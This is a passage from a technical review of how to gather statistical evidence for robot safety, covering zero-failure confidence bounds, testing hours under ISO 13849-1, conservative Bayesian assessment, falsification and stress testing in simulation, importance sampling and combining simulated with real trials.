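It also depends on the motors, the battery and the balance software all working. In Simplex the backup should be simple and verified, but many legged robots balance with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the backup may be as hard to verify as the controller it replaces. A conventional balance controller would be easier to analyse, and a reserve battery could cover a loss of power, but neither helps much if a knee joint breaks. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control that can cope with hardware failures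 and falls among recent research trends. Until such control is dependable, the most reliable protection against a falling robot is to keep people at least a robot's height away from it.

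## How much failure-free testing does a safety claim need?

A safety filter relies on cameras, object detectors and sometimes a robot model that nobody has proved correct, so the evidence for those parts has to come from trials. If a robot completes its trials without a failure, its developers can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. That limit falls slowly as trials accumulate, and safety standards require failure rates so low that demonstrating them by direct testing can take millions of hours.

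### No failures in n trials

Suppose a robot fails each trial with probability *p*, and no trial affects another. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that fails 10% of the time will pass 20 trials in a row about 12% of the time, so 20 trials without a failure are weak evidence that a robot's failure rate is below 10%.

To find the upper confidence bound, set the chance of a clean run to 5% and solve for *p*:

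(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 trials this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all successful | Upper bound on failure probability (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 95% means that if the true failure probability were above the bound, a failure-free run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the robot has a 95% chance of meeting the bound.

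### When some trials fail

The same idea works when a few trials fail. With *k* failures in *n* trials, the bound, called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use it to test reinforcement-learning policies whose inner workings the vendor doesn't reveal. They warn against the textbook formula based on the normal distribution, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate. With no failures, p̂ is 0 and the interval has no width, which would mean that the robot never fails.

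One failure in 50 trials raises the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%. A bound of 1% requires 473 trials if one fails and 299 if none fail.

This is why the missing trial count for the Mercedes-Benz robot matters. If its 96% success rate came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 17.6%, compared with about 4.3% if it came from 9,600 successes in 10,000 attempts.

The simulated delivery vehicle collided in 27 of 500 random trials (5.4%) and in 19 of the 250 trials that started near the obstacle (7.6%). Both rates are within its 10% limit. But the upper bounds are 7.4% for the random trials and about 11% for those near the obstacle, so the tests don't establish that the vehicle meets its limit when it starts near the obstacle.

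### From trials to hours

Standards for safety functions limit dangerous failures per hour rather than per trial. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−λt). This chance falls to 5% at t = 3.0/λ. The table gives this value of *t* for the upper limit of each performance level in ISO 13849-1.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, limit | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots running without pause |
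|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 12 days |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 million | 14 months |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 3.4 years |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |

A single dangerous failure raises the testing required for level d from 3.0 million to about 4.7 million hours, and a second raises it to 6.3 million. All 100 robots would also have to run the same software for 3.4 years, which few developers would accept.

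Testing goes faster if testers deliberately trigger the event that the safety function has to handle. Suppose a person enters a robot's zone once an hour in normal use. One missed detection in a million hours is then one in a million entries. A test rig that pushes a dummy into the zone every 10 seconds could complete 3 million entries in just under a year. The result would apply to people only if the dummy resembled them in clothing and posture, and entered at similar speeds and from similar directions.

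### 275 million miles

The best-known use of the zero-failure formula is in *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report on driverless cars. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

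Even that distance only shows that the death rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive.

Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to support a claim of matching that rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot show that driverless cars are safe enough before release. Driverless fleets have since covered distances of this order, but in everyday service.

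### Comparing two robots

Much robot research asks whether a new policy does better than an old one, which takes more trials than most people expect. Suppose the old policy succeeds 60% of the time and the new one 70%. The number of trials each policy needs is roughly:

n = (1.96·√(2·p̄·(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. The comparison requires 356 trials per policy, or 712 in total.

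Few experiments run nearly enough trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for teaching robot hands. Researchers had tested 89 of them on real hardware but did not report the number of trials for 19 of those. Where they reported trials per task or condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. With 15 trials each, a policy with a 60% success rate would succeed more often than one with a 70% success rate about one time in five.

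Comparing two robots takes fewer trials if both attempt the task from the same starting arrangement. Luck in the arrangement then affects both equally, and only the pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails count as evidence. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference in success rate, assuming that the outcomes differ in 30% of pairs. The same formula gives about 234 pairs for a 10-point difference, compared with 356 unmatched trials per robot. But the 30% is a guess, because published studies don't report how often the outcomes differ.

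### What 61 successes in 100 mean

Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, describes in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* how it let language models control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The Wilson interval, which Abuelsamen also uses, gives a range for the true success rate. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

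(2np̂ + z² ± z·√(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

For n = 100 and p̂ = 0.61 this becomes (125.8 ± 19.5)/207.7, or 51% to 70%.

That range is about right for the model's performance on those ten tasks, but too narrow for how well it controls a humanoid on tasks of this kind in general, because the ten tasks are themselves a sample. A model that can open one door will probably open it again, so the tenth episode on the same door adds little information.

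A standard correction replaces the number of episodes with a smaller effective number:

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here *m* is the number of episodes per task and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same task. If each task had ten episodes, the effect would be:

| Correlation within a task | Effective number of episodes | Range for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 51% to 70% |
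| 0.3 | 27 | 42% to 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 32% to 84% |

With a correlation of 1, the model either always succeeds at a task or always fails, so 100 episodes provide no more information than ten. Testing more tasks would narrow the range far more than running more episodes on the same ones.

### Stopping early

Running a fixed number of trials is wasteful when one robot is clearly better after the first few. But repeatedly checking the results and stopping when they look convincing makes false conclusions more likely.

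Suppose a team plans to run 299 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a robot fails less than 1% of the time. One trial fails, so the team extends the test to 473 trials, the number it would have needed if it had planned to allow one failure from the start. A robot that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 trials and a further 2.6% chance of passing at 473. Its total chance of passing is therefore about 7.6%, so the team has about 92% confidence instead of the 95% it believes it has.

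Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present one that keeps a running score X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with the new policy and one with the old, it updates the score:

X_next = X · (1 + ξ·(r_new − r_old))

Here r_new and r_old are the results, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen before each pair. If X reaches 20, the test stops and the new policy is judged better. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With ξ = 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row would take X past 20 and stop the test.

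The results can also be grades between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks the robot finished, so a robot that sets most of a breakfast table before dropping a cup scores higher than one that never moves. Snyder and colleagues tried several sequential tests on data from an earlier comparison of two policies, with five real and five simulated tasks.

| | Fixed plan | Sequential, success or failure | Sequential, graded |
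|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on a real robot | 500 | 376 to 426 | 260 to 286 |
| Trials in simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 to 1,510 | 598 to 604 |

On the real robot, sequential testing saved 15% to 25% of the trials, and grading raised the saving to 43% to 48%. Grading also made a decision possible on two real tasks where success-or-failure results were inconclusive after 50 trials per policy. The designers had to write the grading rules in advance, with six to eight levels for each task.

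These savings apply only to comparisons between robots. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time still takes 299 trials without a failure, because a robot that fails 1% of the time has slightly more than a 5% chance of passing 298 in a row. Any test that uses only success-or-failure results and accepts a robot after fewer trials gives less than 95% confidence.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

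The calculations so far assume that nothing was known about the machine before the test. But a protective stop with a verified design deserves some credit before its first trial. Bayesian inference can include that credit in a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. The assessor then updates the prior as test results come in.

Nobody can justify a complete prior for failure rates this low. An assessor may have reasons to think a rate is probably below 10⁻⁷ per hour, but little basis for judging how likely 10⁻⁸ is compared with 10⁻⁹. When there are few or no failures to observe, those details of the prior can change the answer a lot.

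In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below ε, the engineers' design goal, instead of a full prior. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues adapted the method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), and Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended it to cars that move to a new city in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

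If the test is free of failures, the worst prior contains just two possible rates. It puts the whole of θ at exactly ε, since a lower rate would make a clean run more likely and so help the machine's case. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the target *p*, since that is the unacceptable rate that a clean run has most trouble ruling out. After *t* clean hours, the confidence that the rate is within the target is:

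θ·e^(−εt) / (θ·e^(−εt) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pt))

Take a safety function with a target of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, and an assessor who is 90% confident that its rate is at most 10⁻⁷. The odds in its favour are 9 to 1 before the test and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. So:

t = ln(19/9) / (10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷) ≈ 830,000 hours

With 100 robots running without pause, the failure-free testing would take a little over 11 months instead of 3.4 years. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues start with 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, which reduces the required failure-free distance from 275 million miles to 69 million.

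The two kinds of 95% mean different things. The standard bound describes how rarely a bad machine would pass the test, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that this machine meets the target, given the prior. And the method doesn't always ask for less testing:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 95% | None |
| 90% | 0.83 million |
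| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 5.7 million |

No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor has stated nothing about lower rates. Less demanding targets are easy to support. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles that work in restricted places such as farms, with a target of one failure per 1,000 miles. If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the rate is no more than a tenth of the target, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 without the prior.

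A failure during the test greatly increases the amount of testing needed. Suppose the assessor also believes that no real machine could have a failure rate below 10⁻¹² per hour. After one failure, the worst-case prior has its 90% probability at 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁷, because a nearly perfect machine would almost never have failed. By this method, the safety function then needs about 14.6 million hours of testing in total, three times as many as the standard bound requires. Assessors who can justify a more detailed prior will need fewer hours.

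### Does the prior decide the answer?

One objection is that the result depends mostly on the prior. In the example, 830,000 hours of testing raised the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who started at 95% would have needed no testing at all. A team that wants approval has an incentive to choose a high θ. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, and they would probably have chosen a very high value.

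The assessor states beliefs only as constraints, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that satisfies them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that this worst prior isn't meant to describe what the assessor believes. A reviewer therefore has a few plain numbers to dispute, whereas optimistic assumptions can be hard to see in the curve of an ordinary prior.

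This protection covers only the claim for which the prior was derived. The worst prior for "the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶" is not the worst for "the next 10,000 hours will be free of failures". Zhao and colleagues show that reusing a worst prior for a different claim gives overly optimistic results.

That answers the objection to the arithmetic, but θ still needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what share of them proved safe over long use. Under the zero-failure formula, an assessor who wants 95% confidence that at least 90% of such systems meet the goal needs 29 earlier systems that all met it. Confirming a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for each system takes about 30 million failure-free hours.

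Makers of simple safety components sold for decades might have records on that scale, but vision-language-action models are too new to have them. The method is therefore better suited to a monitor or protective stop than to the learned controller it guards. Zhao and colleagues likewise expect strong priors to come mainly from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

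### When trials resemble one another

All of these formulas except the correction for repeated tasks assume independent trials. Fifty trials run in one afternoon share lighting, camera calibration and floor, so if the first goes well, the others probably will too. GS and colleagues can restart their simulator from a fresh random state before every episode. A laboratory can't do that with a real room, but it can spread the trials over several days, robots and operators.

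In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) worked out what happens when an assessor has some doubt that trials are independent. In their model, a failure can make another failure on the next trial more likely, less likely or neither. The first possibility, called positive correlation, is the one that weakens the evidence from a failure-free record. In the extreme case, every trial repeats the result of the first, so a million failure-free trials provide no more evidence than one.

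Applying their model to the safety function above, with each hour as one trial, gives these results:

| Prior probability that the hours are positively correlated | Clean hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 million |
| 1% | 1.0 million |
| 5% | Never reached; confidence peaks at about 93% |

Beyond a certain point, more failure-free hours reduce the assessor's confidence. With a 5% doubt, this happens after about 2.2 million hours. Even a good machine with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ should fail eventually. If it never does, the assessor has to take other explanations more seriously, such as tests that are too easy or equipment that doesn't register failures. Salako and Zhao find that a few isolated failures can sometimes leave an assessor more confident than a perfect record would, because they show that the results vary.

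For a machine that might contain no faults, such as a very simple shutdown system, confidence levels off instead of falling, but this exception doesn't apply to learned controllers. The practical remedy is to reduce the doubt, for example by planting known faults to check that the test equipment detects them.

### Tests from the wrong mix of conditions

Independent trials can still mislead if their conditions differ from those of real use. Suppose a robot fails 1% of the time in good light and half the time in dim light, and a warehouse is dim for 30% of its working hours. The robot's overall failure rate there is 15.7%. If the developers run 50 trials in a bright laboratory, the robot has a 60% chance of passing them all. If it does, the formula gives an upper bound of 5.8% on its failure rate, but that bound applies only to the laboratory's conditions.

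Reliability engineers call the real mix of conditions the operational profile. The simplest remedy is to draw test conditions at random from it, but this requires records of the site, such as how often it is dim, wet or crowded. Nobody has those records yet for a new kind of robot.

Moving a tested machine to a new place raises the same problem. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver there. How many more clean miles it needs in a second city depends on how confident the assessor is that the second city is no more dangerous for the car:

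| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Offsetting a 1% doubt that the second city is no worse than the first takes 19 million miles of testing. If the assessor is only 80% confident that it is no worse, the second city needs more testing than the first did, because the assessor has only this belief to rely on and no longer has the original 90% confidence in the design goal. The same calculation applies to a software update.

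Developers who don't know how often each condition will occur can test each one separately. If a robot completes 299 trials without a failure in good light and another 299 in dim light, its failure rate is below 1% in both, and so in any mixture of the two. But the number of trials grows with the number of conditions, and the 1,728 combinations in the AMLAS stop-sign example would take about 517,000. Only a simulator could run that many, and the results would give the failure rate in the simulated world.

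## How far can simulation replace real trials?

A simulator can run far more trials than a laboratory, and nobody gets hurt when a trial goes wrong. Engineers use simulators both to find failures and to estimate how often failures will happen, but results gathered to find failures are almost useless for estimating their frequency.

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language-action model, GR00T-N1.6, on picking up objects in simulation. The robot failed 35.6% of the time in randomly generated scenes and 65.3% of the time when a search program chose the scenes. The program generated a batch of candidate scenes, sorted them by how much they differed from the scenes already tested, and ran the first one in which a classifier trained on the earlier results predicted a failure. The robot and the simulator were the same in both tests, so the gap comes entirely from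 the choice of scenes. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) picked scenes unlike anything in the models' training data, and 92.33% of them caused a failure, but this figure does not estimate how often those robots would fail in use.

A search that finds no violations is equally uninformative about the failure rate. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a language model to search for violations of a requirement on a steam condenser controlled by a neural network. It found none in ten searches of 100 simulations each. FReaK, an older tool, found a violation in all ten of its searches, after 45 simulations on average. The zero-failure formula doesn't apply to the language model's 1,000 simulations, because the model chose each one based on the last. If they had been random trials, the formula would have given an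 upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate.

### Scoring how close a run came to failure

A search works better if each run returns more than a pass or a fail. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, and it assigns every run a number called its robustness. The number is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. The main rules are short:

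- For a simple limit, such as speed ≤ 120, the value at each moment is the margin, 120 − speed.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the stated period.
- "Eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from a person and must come within 0.1 metres of its target at some point in the first 4 seconds. One run might look like this:

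| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to person (m) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Margin: distance − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Distance to target (m) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Margin: 0.1 − distance | −1.1 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

The first requirement has a robustness of 0.2, the smallest margin in its row, and the second has a robustness of 0.05, the largest in its row. The whole run's robustness is the smaller of the two, so it passed narrowly.

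Falsification searches for a starting state and inputs that make this number negative. In an example from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The search varies seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 within those 20 seconds, which gives a robustness of 0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and the robustness falls to −0.21, so these inputs are a counterexample.

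Random sampling never found that violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The language model found it on its first simulation every time, because its instructions named the inputs "throttle" and "brake". Without those names, a smaller model needed 25 simulations on average and failed in one search out of ten. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' method matched or beat the best existing tool on 14 of 21 requirements.

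The method struggles when the robustness score stays the same as the inputs change. This happens with the requirements on the car's gear, which takes only whole values. The language model never found a violation of two of these requirements, while random sampling occasionally did. The choice of units also affects what the search works on. If the target distance in the table were in centimetres, its margin would be 5 and the overall score would be 0.2, so the search would start working on the distance to the person instead.

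### The most likely way to fail

A search that only minimises robustness may return something that would hardly ever happen, such as a sensor that is wrong by 10 metres at exactly the worst moment. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, looks for the most likely path to a failure. A reinforcement learner controls the disturbances, such as sensor noise and the behaviour of other vehicles. At each step the simulator reports how probable the chosen disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as:

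maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here *s* is the state, *a* is the disturbance, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions.

Suppose a car's distance sensor has normally distributed errors, and the car crashes after one error of 4 standard deviations or after four consecutive errors of 1.5. Relative to a run without errors, the likelihood of each path to a crash is the product of e^(−z²/2) over its steps, where z is the size of the error in standard deviations. That gives e^(−8) for the single large error and e^(−4.5) for the four smaller ones, so the second path is about 33 times as likely. An engineer who tested only large single errors would miss this more likely path.

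Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find the same type of failure repeatedly, and to find failures that no controller could have avoided. For example, a pedestrian who steps out 5 metres in front of a car travelling at 54 km/h will be hit whatever the software does. They added knowledge about driving to the learner's reward, and the search then found a wider range of failures, but someone still has to decide which of them are the controller's fault.

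### Testing vision-language-action models with VLATest

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions can be tested in many more ways, since the objects, lighting, camera and wording can all vary. In *VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a program that generates scenes by randomly varying ten features, including each object's type and position, the brightness and the camera angle. They ran seven models on 18,604 scenes.

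With ordinary lighting and familiar objects, the models picked up the right object in 12.8% of scenes on average, and the best of them in 34.4%. They put one object inside another in only 0.5%. Wang and colleagues then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer | 61.3% of earlier successes repeated |
| Camera moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 5° | 34.0% of earlier successes repeated |
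| Objects absent from the training data | Pick-up rate fell from 12.8% to 3.3% |
| Instruction reworded | Pick-up rate fell from 12.8% to 8.6% |
| Four other objects on the table instead of none | Pick-up rate fell from 17.3% to about 8% |

The camera result is the most useful in practice. A knock to the mount could move the camera by 5 centimetres, so the operating domain for such a robot should state the permitted camera position, and maintenance checks should confirm that the camera is still there.

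The seven models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones do far better. GR00T-N1.6 succeeded in 64.4% of the random pick-up scenes that Kanwal and colleagues generated. Success rates also depend on the mix of scenes. Wang and colleagues placed objects at random positions on the table, but in a factory the objects would probably be in a few fixed positions.

### What coverage does and doesn't show

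Scenario coverage measures how much of the range of possible conditions has been tested. It divides the conditions into cells and calculates the share that contain at least one test. Wang and colleagues divided the table top into cells and recorded where the target object had been. For the pick-up task, 100 scenes covered 64% of the positions and 1,000 covered all of them. They concluded from this that their scenes were sufficient.

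That conclusion is too strong, because the measure counts positions and ignores lighting, wording and every combination of the two. Full coverage also requires only one test per cell, and a robot that fails 10% of the time in a cell will pass a single test there nine times in ten. In the tests of GR00T-N1.6, random scenes and most of the guided searches each covered roughly 86% of positions, but the best search found nearly twice as many failures. Coverage is most useful for showing which conditions have not been tested. If the operating domain includes dim light and no test took place in dim light, there is no evidence for the safety claim in that condition.

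Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, is an even weaker measure. The lane-keeping network from the section on proofs has one neuron for each side of the lane. Two tests, with the car 1 centimetre to the left and 1 centimetre to the right, activate both neurons and give 100% coverage, though neither test came near the edge of the lane. A neuron that never activates is still worth investigating, because part of the network has gone untested. Wang and colleagues did not use neuron coverage, partly because it can take a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters.

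### Estimating a rare failure rate

To estimate a rate, the simulated conditions have to occur as often as they do in real use, or the engineers have to correct for the difference. Importance sampling makes that correction. Engineers deliberately simulate dangerous conditions too often, then give each failure a smaller weight:

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

N is the number of simulated runs and xᵢ describes the conditions in run *i*. F is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of those conditions in real use, and q(x) is their probability in the simulation.

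Suppose a robot encounters a wet part once in 10,000 attempts and drops half of the wet parts but none of the dry ones. Its failure rate is 0.00005, or one in 20,000, so it would probably never fail in 1,000 ordinary simulations. If engineers make half of the simulated parts wet, about 250 of 1,000 runs fail. They then weight each failure by the real probability of a wet part divided by the simulated one, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005, the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need nearly 7 million runs to be as precise.

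However, the engineers have to know p(x). If slippery parts are ten times as common as the engineers assumed, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake.

They also depend on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the same robot drops everything when glare from the sun blinds its camera, which happens once in 1,000 attempts. Its true failure rate is then 0.00105, or 21 times the estimate of 0.00005. If the simulation never includes glare, the estimate doesn't change, and the calculated margin of error stays small because it comes from the same runs.

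Including a little glare hardly helps. If one simulated run in 100,000 has glare, the formula is correct on average, but 99% of 1,000-run tests contain no glare and produce the same wrong estimate. The other 1% usually contain one glare run, whose weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 10%.

Automatic samplers can also find one kind of failure and miss another, because many of them start from broad conditions and then concentrate on the failures they find. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate regions of failure. A sampler that put very few runs far from the known failures missed the third region, which biased its estimate. The paper's own method spreads its runs more widely and did better.

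A simple precaution is to draw a tenth of the runs from the real mix of conditions. No weight can then exceed 10, which also allows a guaranteed bound to be calculated from a limited number of runs. But a 95% chance of seeing the glare problem at least once requires 2,995 runs from the real mix, and so about 30,000 runs in total. The precaution limits the error an overlooked failure can cause, but it finds such failures no faster than ordinary random testing.

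### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate in simulation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, a method that uses real trials to correct for the difference between simulation and reality. SureSim is based on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements.

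The team runs *n* scenes both on the real robot and in the simulator, and N further scenes in the simulator alone. With Y for a real score and f for a simulated one, the simplest version of the estimate is:

μ̂ = (average of f over the N extra scenes) + (average of Y − f over the n paired scenes)

The second term measures the simulator's error and corrects for it. In the first experiment, a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate had to do the same with other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Badithela and colleagues scored each attempt from 0, if the arm never grasped the object, to 1 for complete success. In the paired scenes, the average score was 0.246 on the real robot and 0.188 in simulation. The extra simulated scenes averaged 0.174. The estimate is therefore 0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232.

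The method narrows the confidence interval. With 60 real objects alone, the 90% interval was 0.187 wide, and adding 700 simulated objects reduced it to 0.16. The method required over 25% fewer real trials than reaching that width with real trials alone. In the other two experiments, the model π0 put objects in a box from several starting positions.

| Experiment | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference, Y − f | Real trials saved |
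|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

With unlimited simulation and large samples, the fraction of real trials still needed is roughly the variance of the difference between real and simulated scores divided by the variance of the real scores. For the tomato policy that ratio is 0.52, so this simulator could save at most about half the real trials. To raise the correlation between real and simulated scores, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in simulation and in the real trials, and averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real one.

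The confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, because a poor simulator only makes the method less efficient. But several other conditions have to hold:

- The team draws the paired scenes and the extra scenes at random from the same operating domain.
- It chooses which scenes to run on the real robot at random, not by convenience.
- Scores have fixed limits, such as 0 and 1.
- Nobody adjusts the simulator to fit the paired results.

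The experiments met the first condition only approximately. The real objects came from a collection of about 120, while the extra simulated ones came from a separate library, because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists. In the second experiment, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. That gap could be due to chance, but if the library objects are harder, the estimate is too low by about 0.05, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this bias.

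### Why rare failures still need real trials

The experiment where simulation saved no real trials is the one most like a safety test, because the robot almost always succeeded. Its average score in real trials was 0.983, and the simulator could not predict which few attempts would go wrong.

A short calculation shows that the problem is general. A real failure either happens in a scene where the simulated robot also fails, or in one where the simulated robot succeeds. So:

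P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure, simulated success)

More simulation can estimate the first term on the right to any desired precision. Only paired trials provide evidence about the second term, and the zero-failure formula applies to them as it does to other real trials. After 60 pairs in which the real robot never failed where the simulated one succeeded, the second term could still be as high as 4.9%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 such pairs, but 299 real trials without a failure would show, without any simulation, that the robot fails less than 1% of the time, with the same confidence.

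Simulation therefore reduces the number of real trials needed to estimate an average score, but to show that failures are rare with fewer real trials, a team must also assume something about the simulator's errors. The team could make that assumption explicit by using simulation results to support the prior confidence in a conservative Bayesian assessment, though a reviewer would then ask for reasons to trust the simulator.

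### How a simulator earns trust

Researchers usually check a simulator by comparing its results with real ones, but different comparisons support different claims. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained only on data from real robots in 120 simulated household tasks. The best model, π0.5, succeeded 28.0% of the time. The paper reports that its results correlate with those of real-world benchmarks, which supports using the simulator to decide which model is better. The correlation doesn't show that π0.5 would succeed 28.0% of the time on the same tasks in real homes, because a simulator that halved every model's success rate would still rank the models correctly.

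A simulator can match a real robot's average performance and still disagree with it about individual scenes. In the π0 experiment with three starting positions, the average was 0.932 in simulation and 0.983 on the real robot, but the correlation between simulated and real results was close to zero. The real robot was no more likely to fail in scenes where the simulated one had failed, so searching that simulator for failures would have revealed very little about the real robot.

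In Wang and colleagues' VLATest, the model that was best at picking up objects succeeded in 34.4% of simulated scenes, but its developers had reported 92% on their own set of skills. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to the models. Harder scenes probably explain part of the gap, and simulated images that look unlike real camera images may explain some of the rest. Only paired trials could separate these two causes.

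The most direct way to check a simulator used to find failures is to recreate those failures on the real robot and count how many occur. Liao and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They corrected the failures found in simulation, trained the models on the corrected movements, and report that success on real hardware rose by 57.5%. Some of the simulated failures were therefore probably realistic, although extra training on the same tasks might have helped anyway.

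All of these comparisons use task success or a graded version of it. A simulator can correctly predict whether a gripper will lift a cup and still be badly wrong about how hard the arm presses on a hand, because contact force depends on how skin and padding deform. A team that wants to use simulated contact forces in a safety argument has to compare them with forces measured on a real robot, at the speeds and contact points the argument covers.

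## What should be measured besides whether the robot succeeds?

A robot that drops a cup twice before putting it on the shelf has the same success rate as one that never drops it. Researchers have proposed automatic measures of how well a robot moves and how certain its model is. Safety engineers measure how close a machine comes to hurting someone.

### Grading 908 successful runs

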